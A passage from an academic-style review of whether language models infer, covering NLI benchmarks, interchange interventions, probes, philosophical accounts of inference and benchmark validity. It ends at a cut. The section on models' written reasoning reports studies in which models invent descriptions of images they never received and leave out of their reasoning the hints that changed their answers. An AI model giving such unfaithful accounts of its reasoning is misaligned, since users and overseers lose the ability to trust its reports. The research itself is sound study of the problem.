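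- **Causation** is what the answer depends on inside the model. Researchers change an internal state and see whether the answer changes.

Encoding alone is weak evidence because a model can contain information it never uses. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. A probe could read the subject's gender from this neuron perfectly, but the neuron couldn't affect what the model writes.

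### Copying a state from one example to another

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) collected all three grades of evidence about one NLI model in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They made 2,678 sentence pairs by replacing a noun in an SNLI sentence with a more general or more specific one. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers," but the reverse pair is neutral. Without "not," the two labels swap. The sentences in each pair differ by only one noun, so counting shared words doesn't help a model choose the label.

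A BERT model trained on SNLI correctly labeled 94.4% of the sentence pairs without "not", but only 2.2% of the pairs with it. The model apparently used the relation between the nouns swapped in each pair, such as flowers and plants, but not the negation. SNLI has only 38 examples with a negation in both sentences, so the model had little data from which to learn how negation affects the label. After further training on some negated pairs, it correctly labeled 90.0% of other negated pairs, whose swapped nouns had not appeared in that training.

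This suggests that the model had learned a general rule, but Geiger and colleagues considered it weak evidence, because a correct answer doesn't establish what happens inside. They wrote down the rule they had in mind:

1. Find out whether the premise's noun is more specific or more general than the hypothesis's noun.
2. If the sentences contain "not," reverse that relation.
3. Answer "entailment" if the result is specific-to-general, and "neutral" otherwise.

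If BERT follows this rule, it must store the relation between the nouns somewhere. Researchers trained probes on 36 internal states, taken from each of BERT's 12 layers at three positions in the input (the two nouns and a marker at the start). The probes could recover the relation from 34 of the 36 states. Because they succeeded on almost every state, the result is little evidence of which states BERT uses, if any.

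To find out, they used an *interchange intervention*, which copies a state from one example into another. Here is how it works with two word pairs that the paper uses as an illustration:

1. Run BERT on "The man is not climbing trees" and "The man is not climbing elms." The correct answer is "entailment."
2. Run it on "The girl has pugs" and "The girl has dogs." The correct answer is again "entailment." Save BERT's internal state for "dogs" at a chosen layer.
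3. Run the example about trees again, but at that layer replace the state for "elms" with the saved one, and let BERT finish as usual.
4. Compare the new answer with what the rule predicts.

| Run | Relation between nouns | "Not" present? | Answer by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, elms | General to specific | Yes | Entailment |
| Pugs, dogs | Specific to general | No | Entailment |
| Trees, elms, with the state from "dogs" | Specific to general | Yes | Neutral |

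If two runs both give "entailment" but have different relations, copying the state from one into the other should therefore change the answer to "neutral." If the copied state held BERT's answer instead of the relation, the answer would stay "entailment." Copying a state from an example with the same relation should also leave the answer unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues tried some interventions at all 36 places and chose the most promising place, the hypothesis's noun at the third layer. They then intervened there using every possible pair of examples, about 7 million interventions in all. They found four separate groups, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, within which every intervention had the predicted effect. If copying a state made the answer random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would be below one in 100 million.

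Chance is therefore not a serious explanation, but the four groups contain only 245 examples, or 9% of the dataset. The researchers also picked the groups after seeing which interventions worked. The largest group involves only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns, so its examples resemble one another and may react alike for that reason. On the other hand, the search could have missed larger groups, and BERT may store the relation elsewhere for other examples. The paper's conclusion that BERT "at least partially embeds" the rule seems fair.

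The experiment also does not rule out that the state for "dogs" might record only that "dogs" is a fairly general word, without comparing it to "pugs." Copying that state could then have much the same effect, even though BERT would not be working out a relation between the two sentences. This explanation is still much narrower than word matching in general.

Anthropic used a similar method on a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found internal features that represented Texas and contributed to the answer, "Austin." When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento." This is good evidence that the model connected two facts, which Trivedi and colleagues could only estimate from behaviour. The researchers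 also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin," so the model seems to have used both inference and association at the same time. A behavioural test with only one possible verdict would have missed this. But the researchers' method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### One network, many explanations

Copying a whole state assumes that the model keeps the relation in one place. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so newer methods first learn a mapping, φ, that expresses a state in new coordinates. Researchers apply φ to the states from both runs, replace one part of φ(first state) with the same part of φ(second state), and apply the inverse, φ⁻¹, to turn the result back into a state the network can process. They train φ so that the network's answers match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

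The danger is that the mapping does the work. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then under five assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly. They assume that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different internal states;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer;
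- the network has enough parts, in the right order, to pair with the algorithm's steps;
- the network gives the right answers on the task.

This works because, if every input has its own internal state, a complicated enough φ can in effect contain a table of the right answers. It can identify which two inputs a researcher has combined and send the combination to a state that produces whatever answer the algorithm predicts.

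The last assumption excludes networks that can't do the task, but in their experiments they found the match in such networks too. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to," which should continue with "Juana." The algorithm stores the order of the names and uses it to choose one. With a flexible φ, it perfectly matched untrained language models, whose weights were still random. Those models had learned nothing, so they couldn't have been following the algorithm.

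A network can also fit several explanations without such a powerful mapping. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The rule about nouns has the same form, since its answer is "entailment" when either the premise's noun is the more specific one or the sentences contain "not," but not both. A model could store the relation between the nouns and then reverse it when "not" appears, as the rule does, or it could check separately for each of the two combinations that give "entailment."

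The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could search it thoroughly. They found 85 parts that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest, and each part could be interpreted as a set of logical steps in 536 ways on average. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect ways to map one or the other onto the network, and both algorithms could be mapped. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the network had to learn several logical functions at once, so the problem may be less severe in models that have to do more with each neuron, though nobody can count the explanations for a large language model.

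### Limits, new inputs and controls

One reply is to allow only simple mappings. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues restricted φ to linear functions, the match was poor for untrained models and became nearly perfect only as the model learned the task. A good method seems likely to behave this way, but they say they can't formally justify their intuition that this result favours linear mappings, and some real models seem to store information in nonlinear ways.

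*Parasite Features* then showed that linear mappings can mislead as well. Take the unconnected neuron that records gender, and let g be its value, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let n be a value that does control the verb, −1 for "is" and 1 for "are." Now re-express each state with the linear mapping

u = g, v = n − g.

For "The man next to the counter," g = −1 and n = −1, so u = −1 and v = 0. For "The woman next to the counter," g = 1 and n = −1, so u = 1 and v = −2. Copying u from the woman's sentence into the man's gives u = 1 and v = 0. Converting back gives n = u + v = 1, so the model writes "are." This makes the subject's gender appear to decide whether the verb is plural, even though the neuron for gender isn't connected to anything.

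Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a mapping with this kind of effect in a real language model, Pythia-1b, without adding a neuron. Nobody would believe that English verbs depend on the subject's gender, so that result is harmless. Their other example is more worrying because the explanation is plausible. People carry a one when they add 27 and 64, and researchers had suggested that language models do too. Sutter and colleagues used a linear mapping to locate a "carry" in Llama 3.1 8B. When they replaced it with the carry from a sum with nothing to carry, the model's answer changed from 91 to 81. But when they deleted the carry's two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of such sums right, compared with 99.1% before. It apparently hadn't needed them, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

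Another reply is to test the explanation on new inputs. The flexible mappings for sentences like the one about Juana failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that φ had partly memorized names. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also favor judging such explanations by how well they generalize and predict. They connect the problem to older "triviality arguments" in philosophy, which convinced many that pairing a system's states with an algorithm's steps was too easy a standard for saying that the system runs the algorithm. But the misleading mappings in *Parasite Features* also worked on new inputs, including sentences and sums that the researchers had held back for testing.

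Controls also help when judging evidence from inside a model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "brain activity" related to social emotions. The paper recommends testing any explanation of a network against explicit alternatives, and gives examples of methods that find plausible explanations for networks with random weights. If an explanation fits an untrained network just as well as the trained one, it isn't evidence of what the trained one learned.

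Stricter standards can also exclude too much. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, which they called an "interpretability illusion." *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition.

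Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Several may do equally well if somebody only wants to predict or control a model. For the question of inference, it doesn't matter which explanation is correct if every one that fits the network has it working out what follows from the premise. The question stays open if one explanation involves inference, another doesn't, and the evidence can't separate them. Behavioural tests face the same problem, but interventions can eliminate rivals that always give the same answers as inference. For example, an algorithm that stores the relation between two nouns and one that stores only the final label may never differ in behaviour, yet they react differently when somebody copies a state.

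Christopher Potts, who worked on the 2020 experiment, writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would in the near term rely mainly on large teams to test its behaviour for weaknesses. Analysis of internal states would support their work, and would become more important as behavioural tests began to fail.

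### What a model writes about its own reasoning

A model's written reasoning is text the model produces, so it is behaviour rather than a view of what happens inside.

Asadi and colleagues, who found that models kept much of their accuracy without images, also read the reasoning that accompanied those answers. The models seldom mentioned guessing or using clues in the question's wording. Instead, they described images that would have justified their answers, and Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those of real images. On a separate set of questions with missing images, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images of five types, 200 times for each type. It reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanomas, more often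 than normal results.

If a model can write such a description without an image, it would probably write one whether or not it used the image it was given. The description is therefore almost no evidence that the model used the image, however careful it sounds.

Internal states may distinguish the cases better than behaviour does. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could detect when two open models that had been given an image were answering as if they hadn't. Nobody can observe this directly, so they ran each question with and without the image. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer both times in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, it said it couldn't tell. They reworded each question four times and looked for cases where one wording led to a mirage-like answer and another didn't.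 This gave them matched pairs with the same image and nearly the same question.

On questions about medical scans, linear probes trained on the matched pairs identified the label 75% of the time for one model and 72% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that saw only the words of the answers got 62% and 59%, so the states contained information that the word classifier missed. Without the matching, the word classifier did better than the linear probes on every benchmark.

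Another kind of probe scored up to 98% by using the difference between the model's states with and without the image. But the labels also came from comparing those two runs, so this probe had an easier task. The labels are also uncertain, because a model can use an image and still give the answer it would have given without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. It belongs to the middle grade because the states encode the difference, but nobody has yet changed them to see whether the answer changes too.

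Researchers can test whether written reasoning reflects what caused an answer by changing the cause and checking whether the text mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) did this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favored a certain option. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning should have mentioned it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Newer models may do better or worse. Omitting the hint shows that the written reasoning is incomplete, but some of the steps it does contain may still have contributed to the answer.

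Researchers can also change the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each written step becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect the answer, whereas an explanation written afterward can't. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic, cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake and checked whether the answer changed. On some tasks it often did, and on others the model mostly gave the same answer. If the answer reflects the inserted mistake, the written steps affected it. An unchanged answer could mean that the model ignored the steps or that it corrected the mistake.

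## Would any evidence be sufficient, given what inference is?

Even if researchers knew every step a model took to reach an answer, they would still have to decide whether those steps were inference. Some philosophers say that a thinker infers only if they see the premises as supporting the conclusion. Others require a reliable ability to draw the right conclusions, or a certain kind of process inside the thinker. Evidence that satisfies one account can be irrelevant to another.

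### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

*What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) gives the example of someone who wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet. Under what Boghossian calls the taking condition, she infers this only if she takes her premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason.

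Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, defends the condition with the example of a gloomy man who doesn't meet it. Whenever the man thinks that he is having fun, he goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but he has not inferred it. His having fun isn't his reason for believing that there is suffering, and nobody could accuse him of reasoning badly. A language model that had merely learned which sentences tend to follow which might likewise produce sentences that depend on its input without inferring them.

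The condition also explains why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, although it follows from them. There are too many steps in between for anyone to see at once how the axioms support the theorem.

The best-known objection is a regress. Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion is a belief, T, that if both premises are true then the streets are wet. To get from T and the premises to the conclusion, the woman seems to need another inference. That inference requires a belief that T and the premises together support the conclusion, which requires a further inference, and so on, so she never reaches the conclusion. A similar problem arises if she inferred T, because she would also have had to take the premises of that inference to support T.

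Boghossian once thought these regresses couldn't be overcome, but now thinks he can answer both. The woman accepts T without inferring it, because it simply strikes her that whenever premises like these are true, the conclusion must be true too. She also doesn't need another inference to apply it, just as a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left can let that general intention guide her stroke without any reasoning. In quick, everyday inferences the taking is tacit, much as people still follow the rules for unlocking a phone after they have stopped thinking about them.

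The tennis player example also supports Boghossian's critics. If a general state can guide someone who doesn't reason from it, a rule built into a system could perhaps guide that system too. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that following such a rule is enough for implicit taking. Wright (2012) would drop the taking condition. Without disputing that the condition is coherent, Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that it can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference, and that inference makes sense without it.

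For Boghossian, no experiment on a present-day model would be sufficient evidence of inference. He excludes "machine inferences" because people don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning. At best, they hold the designers, builders or users responsible. He acknowledges choosing the notion of inference that matters for judging whether a person is rational. He grants that a looser notion, on which one state leads to another because of their contents, may well fit what people call inference in animals and machines. His view is therefore compatible with finding this looser kind of inference in a language model.

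Someone could also keep the taking condition and drop the demand for responsibility. Researchers would then look for an internal state that represents the premise as supporting the hypothesis, and use interchange interventions to check whether the conclusion depends on it. NLI is poorly suited to this test because the task itself asks whether the premise supports the hypothesis, so a state that represents "entailment" may just encode the answer the model is about to give. A better task would have the model draw the conclusion and then use it for something.

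The taking condition even casts doubt on the claim that inference must use the input. Suppose a man is sure that his neighbors are plotting against him and takes every piece of news to support this. He would fail any test of input use, because he reaches the same conclusion whatever he reads. But he believes the conclusion because he takes the news to support it, so on Boghossian's account he is inferring, though very badly. Adjusting one's answers to the premise seems to be a requirement for *competent* inference.

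### Being able to do it reliably

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have tried to say what it means for a model to have a capability. Their running example is Kevin, who sorts Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He might get one vase right by luck, or one wrong because the light was bad. Even if he got a perfect score, he might have memorized those particular vases, or sorted them by wear when only the forgeries happened to be worn.

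On their definition, a model can do a task if there are some conditions, such as a suitable prompt, under which its output is reliably correct when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. They suggest testing what an output was directed at by changing parts of the input. The output should change when the changed part matters and stay the same when it doesn't.

Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If the prompt also told it to say 57 whatever the question was, it would give the same answer for 24 + 34, so it was not adding. If the prompt told it to pick a random number between 50 and 60, its answer might change when somebody wrote "plus" instead of "+". For NLI, Srikanth and Rudinger's edits already provide the first part of the test.

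Harding and Sharadin would discard outputs not directed at the task and score the rest. This is fair to a model that misunderstood the prompt, but it can overstate the ability of one that seldom attempts the task. If a model attempts to infer on only 40 of 1,000 pairs and gets 38 right, it scores 95% without attempting the other 960. Harding and Sharadin advise caution in such cases and suggest that researchers may need to look inside the model.

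A model's failures also need careful interpretation. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine the common argument that if a model fails a task for which some capability is enough, it probably lacks that capability. They accept that failures can be evidence, but only if nothing else explains them better. A model that miscounts the letter "r" in "strawberry" may have received the word as the three chunks "str," "aw" and "berry," which makes the mistake more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People have predictable lapses too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although the Ark was Noah's.

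On this approach, it doesn't matter much how a model gets its answers. Harding and Sharadin say that if Kevin had memorized every Ming vase there is, it would be fair to say he can detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, a system that stored the right label for every possible pair of sentences could do NLI. A complete record of correct answers would then be sufficient evidence, but researchers only ever see a sample. Harding and Sharadin also concede that their test can't separate abilities that never differ in behaviour. They consider "genuine" understanding of meaning and sensitivity to which words occur together a plausible example.

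### A machine with every answer stored

Many people would say that a system with stored answers infers nothing. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block defended the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent. Block later made a similar point that the same movements might be a throw if they had one mental cause and a dance to get ants off if they had another.

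Block's main argument is a thought experiment about a machine that holds typed conversations of limited length. Its programmers work out everything a judge could type and build a table with a sensible reply to every possible partial conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It passes any test that fits within the limit, but the programmers did all the thinking.

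A machine that looks up its replies in a table is extremely sensitive to its input, because every conversation has its own entry and a different first word can lead to a different reply an hour later. An NLI version would have an entry for every pair of sentences up to some length. It would change its answer whenever an edit changed the label, distinguish sentences whose subject and object had been swapped, and answer every contrast set correctly. If this machine infers nothing, no behavioural test within that length can be sufficient evidence of inference.

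An obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If the judge has ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10⁸⁰ ways to type the first 80 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) uses the age of the universe to calculate how long a conversation the machine could handle, and shows that the time needed for communication shortens the limit further.

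Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible, so the machine's size doesn't answer his objection to the claim that behaviour *guarantees* intelligence. But size matters a great deal for evidence, because if the laws of nature rule out a rival explanation, we needn't give it any weight when a real system passes a long test.

The reply is weaker for short inputs. With ten choices for each of 20 words, there are 10²⁰ pairs of sentences. Storing their labels would take about 25 million terabytes, which is physically possible. Writing the labels would be harder, taking about three trillion years at one label per second. In any case, the more serious rivals in NLI are small, such as word matching, which takes only a few lines of code.

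Some defenders of behavioural tests deny that the table must be mindless. An engineer could in principle produce it by optimizing an intelligent program until every answer had been worked out in advance, and they see no reason why the program's mental states should vanish in the process. This argument seems less convincing for inference, because although an answer key may record somebody's reasoning, looking up an answer doesn't repeat that reasoning.

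Language models aren't tables of this kind. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that models memorize some of their training text word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited and they demonstrably write things that were not in it. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, adds that a model is copying only if the prompt and its response occurred together in the training data, and there isn't enough text in the world for that to happen routinely.

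### Which processes would count?

Block argues that the internal process matters, but his argument leaves open which process is inference. Millière and Buckner start from a distinction drawn by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Some computations depend on particular contents, as when a model learns to follow "Curiosity killed the" with "cat." Others, such as *modus ponens*, apply the same procedure to any content, whether the premises are about rain or tennis.

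Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum set a high standard for inference. As Millière and Buckner describe it, the procedure must follow a logical rule and work on representations structured like sentences. Buckner's own standard is much lower, and animals that use mental maps and rules of thumb can meet it.

Boghossian discusses two animals that show what a lower standard might still exclude. A frog will swallow a rolling metal pellet as if it were a fly, then swallow the next one too. The piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops pretending when the animal is one it has learned is harmless. Both respond to what is in front of them, but Hilary Kornblith, who uses the comparison, credits only the plover with reasoning, because it combines what it sees with stored information. Boghossian does not credit either animal with reasoning.

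Some evidence suggests that neural networks can learn general procedures. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that learned to trace variables through short programs. If a program sets b to 7 and then a to b, the network has to work out that a is 7. It began training with cruder rules tied to particular contents, but interventions on its internal states showed that it had learned a mechanism that works the same way for any variables and values. Millière and Buckner call this a clear case of a general procedure, but leave open whether it meets Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard.

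Models trained on ordinary text are harder to judge. Some appear to form a general circuit for syllogisms, but world knowledge encoded in the model can override it when the conclusion is unbelievable. If so, the belief bias measured by McKenna and colleagues, among others, doesn't show that these models lack an inferential process, since a second process may be interfering with it. People are also more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if they already believe its conclusion.

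### The dispute over language models

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, denies that language models reason. Højer defines reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically, and describes a language model as a *Markov kernel*, a function κ that gives each possible next token a probability based only on the current input text x. On this view, apparent logic is a regularity in κ that the model learned from its training data.

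Højer defines two such regularities. The first, transformation invariance, says that rewording a text without changing its logic should hardly change the probabilities. For every logic-preserving change t,

d(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε,

where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose that a model gives "entailment," "neutral" and "contradiction" probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and after a rewording gives them 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The distance is (0.20 + 0.17 + 0.03)/2 = 0.20. A model with a smaller ε is less sensitive to irrelevant changes.

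Inferential invariance concerns a rule such as *modus ponens*. Whenever y follows from x by the rule, the model should be nearly certain to produce y:

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ,

and this should still hold after rewording. The definition works for questions with one correct answer, such as an NLI label. It is less suitable for open-ended text. If two different conclusions follow from x by the same rule, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so δ must be at least 0.5 even for a perfect reasoner.

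A model with very small ε and δ would do well on the tests of edits and rewordings described earlier, but this wouldn't satisfy Højer, who says that such measurements only illustrate how stable the kernel is. On this view, nothing in a model's design or training objective *enforces* logic. Højer prefers to say that models perform "inference," as statisticians use the word for prediction from data. Philosophers like Boghossian do the reverse and use "inference" for the more demanding notion.

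The kernel description can't settle the matter, because it fits too many systems. A program that correctly applies the rules of logic to short texts is also a kernel, with probabilities of 0 and 1. So is Block's table, and the two could have exactly the same probabilities. Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake, the "redescription fallacy" of arguing that because a model learned by predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Højer is right that nothing in the training guarantees consistency, but a system can do something well without a guarantee. AI systems have since found long proofs that passed a machine check.

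Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, take nearly the opposite view. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and say it can be "purely behavioral." Reasoning models imitate a person thinking aloud, then build on what they have written, test it and correct it. Kempt and Lavie accept that this reasoning is brittle, that models lack common sense, and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it. They reply that people also learn to reason by copying others, and often use methods they don't fully understand.

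Whether a simulation is the real thing depends on what it simulates. Simulating addition still gives the sum, although simulating a storm doesn't get anyone wet. Kempt and Lavie need reasoning to be like addition in this respect, but their definition doesn't quite establish that it is. To exclude Block's lookup table, which also solves problems, they would have to say what makes an intellectual capacity a system's "own." They also cite a finding that meaningless filler tokens can sometimes replace a model's written steps without making the result worse. In those cases, imitating thinking aloud can't be what solves the problem.

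By Rothschild's standard, a system reasons if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences across many of the areas that people reason about, such as causes, numbers and other people's goals, and does so by more than memorization. In one of his examples, GPT-4 had to say what happens to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. Rothschild thinks that once we see that models aren't just repeating their training data, it takes little further argument to conclude that they infer.

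That step is a little hasty, because a model that matches words isn't parroting either. Success across varied tasks does help, since a trick that works on photo captions is unlikely to also work on uneven tables. But we can't infer from Rothschild's conclusion about models in general how one of them reached a particular answer.

For Millière and Buckner, whether language models reason depends partly on how reasoning is defined. They find the case for language models tenuous if reasoning requires beliefs and a thinker who endorses each step, but they see growing evidence that transformers can, "in principle, if not in practice," meet a definition that requires only the right kind of transition between structured representations.

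The table compares six accounts, the last of which is Højer's. "Input use" means a model's answers adjust to the premise over a fair range of examples. "Robust performance" means the answers are right across a large and varied sample, including edited examples. "Internal structure" means interventions have revealed the process or state that the account requires. Not all of the philosophers discussed these kinds of evidence, so several entries are interpretations. For instance, Kempt and Lavie accept brittle reasoning as reasoning, which suggests they would find robust performance sufficient but not necessary.

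| What inference or reasoning requires | Input use | Robust performance | Internal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the premises to support the conclusion, and being responsible for doing so | Neither | Neither | Necessary |
| A capability directed at the task | Necessary | Necessary | Neither |
| A broad ability that goes beyond memorization | Necessary | Necessary and sufficient | Neither |
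| A general, rule-governed process | Necessary | Neither | Necessary and sufficient |
| Successful imitation of reasoning | Necessary | Sufficient | Neither |
| Logic that the system's design or training enforces | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |

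## How are claims about benchmarks and reasoning argued, and how are they weakened?

People usually argue that a model reasons by citing a score, such as RoBERTa's 91% on SNLI, whichever account of inference they accept. The argument from that score to "language models can reason" has four steps, and any of them can fail.

| Step | What it assumes | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to the dataset | The model would do about as well on other examples made the same way | Luck, memorized answers, or a scoring program that misreads the model's output |
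| From the dataset to the task | The examples represent the task fairly | Artifacts, or a narrow choice of examples |
| From the task to the ability | A model needs the ability to do the task well | A shortcut that also works |
| From this model to others | Other models would do the same | Different training, design or size |

Small doubts about each step can leave considerable doubt about the whole argument. If each of the four steps has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is only about 66%.

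### Does a benchmark measure what its name says?

Psychologists have long had this problem, because they can't measure personality directly, as they can height. They say a test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is meant to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 experts reviewing the papers. Nearly a fifth of the benchmarks were about reasoning.

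They found weaknesses at each of the first three steps. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a test with 100 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a small lead over another model may be luck. More than a quarter of the benchmarks used examples that were easy to get, which can make a dataset unrepresentative. For example, the AIME mathematics exam doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use convenient numbers, and a model that scores well on it may not do as well with larger numbers.

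The inference from task performance to ability was often the weakest step. Most papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These figures are approximate because reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, as an example. They consider it a generally valid test of math at that level, although models have probably seen some of the questions in training. But its creators also described it as a probe of "informal reasoning" and attributed its difficulty partly to "logical reasoning." A good score is much better evidence of skill in school math than of logical reasoning, because the problems also test reading and arithmetic.

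*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks. Different benchmarks for the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and their scores should be less closely related to scores for other abilities (discriminant validity). The first check can mislead when two benchmarks share a flaw. For example, a model could score well on both SNLI and MNLI by using habits common to the paid writers of both, without making any inference.

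Generalizing from one model to others can also go wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020), a survey of weaknesses in NLI research, distinguishes a trained model from its design, because a failure may come from the training data instead of the design. Researchers can check this by training the same design on better examples. BERT did very well on HANS after training on similar pairs, so its design hadn't caused the original failure.

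This otherwise careful survey goes too far once, when it says that good results from partial-input baselines suggest "that models learn to exploit" artifacts. The baselines do exploit them, but models that see the full input may not.

### What researchers claimed for NLI

The claim that NLI is a necessary test is older than the large datasets. In *Entailment, intensionality and text understanding*, Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues (2003) proposed testing whether programs could detect entailments and contradictions. One of their examples pairs "No civilians were killed in the Najaf suicide bombing" with "Two civilians died in the Najaf suicide bombing." Anyone who understands both sentences can tell that they contradict each other. Condoravdi and colleagues called this ability a "minimal, necessary criterion" for understanding language, and said it was clearly not sufficient.

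Condoravdi and colleagues claim that if a system understands the sentences, it detects the contradiction. On this view, a system that misses the contradiction hasn't understood the sentences, but one that catches it may or may not have. Even a failure doesn't always show poor understanding of language, though. Someone who doesn't know that belladonna is another name for deadly nightshade won't see that an instruction to uproot one is an instruction to uproot the other, and Condoravdi and colleagues attribute this to poor knowledge of botany.

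They also warned against testing for a mere symptom. Measles spots disappear when the disease is cured, but also when they are bleached or covered with make-up, so a good test of a cure has to look for the infection. They thought drawing inferences was part of understanding, not just a symptom of it. But a correct label on an NLI example is only a symptom, and a hypothesis-only model can produce it.

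In 2017, Yoav Goldberg made the converse claim, quoted by Poliak and colleagues, that "solving [NLI] perfectly entails human level understanding of language." This makes perfect performance a sufficient condition for understanding. If this claim and the one from 2003 were both true, a system would understand language if and only if it solved NLI perfectly.

But Condoravdi and colleagues reject Goldberg's half. They say that understanding a text requires being able to relate it to other texts, which NLI tests directly, and knowing what the world would be like if it were true, which NLI doesn't test directly. They also think the two abilities are connected, so somebody who solved NLI perfectly might well have both.

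No dataset could show that a system met Goldberg's condition anyway. Annotators often disagree about the labels, so it isn't clear what a perfect score would mean. In the same year, Nangia and colleagues, whom Poliak and colleagues also quote, made the bolder claim that a system must handle "nearly the full complexity" of language understanding to perform *well* at NLI. If "NLI" means the existing datasets, this is false, because a hypothesis-only model beat the best published system on the SPR dataset. If it means the task those datasets are meant to represent, the claim may still be true, but then a high score on a dataset doesn't show that a system can handle that complexity.

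### Four ways to weaken a claim

Researchers who discover that they have claimed too much can usually keep part of the claim. These are four common ways to do it:

| Change | Stronger claim | Weaker claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Does not" to "might not" | This model does not use the premise | This model might not use the premise |
| "All" to "some" | All models trained on SNLI use the premise | Some models trained on SNLI use the premise |
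| Model to dataset | This model guesses from the hypothesis | This dataset lets a model guess from the hypothesis |
| "Necessary" to "desired" | A system must use both texts to infer | A good system should use both texts |

Each change makes the claim less informative. A claim with "might" is compatible with almost any result, so it is more useful as a reason to run a test than as a conclusion. A single exception refutes a claim about "all" models but not one about "some" models, which needs only one example to be true. Many sentences use neither word, so "NLI models use context" could mean all, most or a few of them, just as "mosquitoes carry malaria" is true although most mosquitoes don't.

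The inference from model to dataset holds in only one direction. If a model ignores the premise and still beats chance, the dataset must allow labels to be predicted without the premise. But a dataset can allow this even if a particular model doesn't do it. The last change, from "necessary" to "desired", is one that Poliak and colleagues left open by writing "necessary, or at least desired." It removes the *modus tollens* argument, because if using the premise is only desired, a model that ignores it falls short of an ideal, and we can't conclude that it isn't reasoning.

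### "But they don't"

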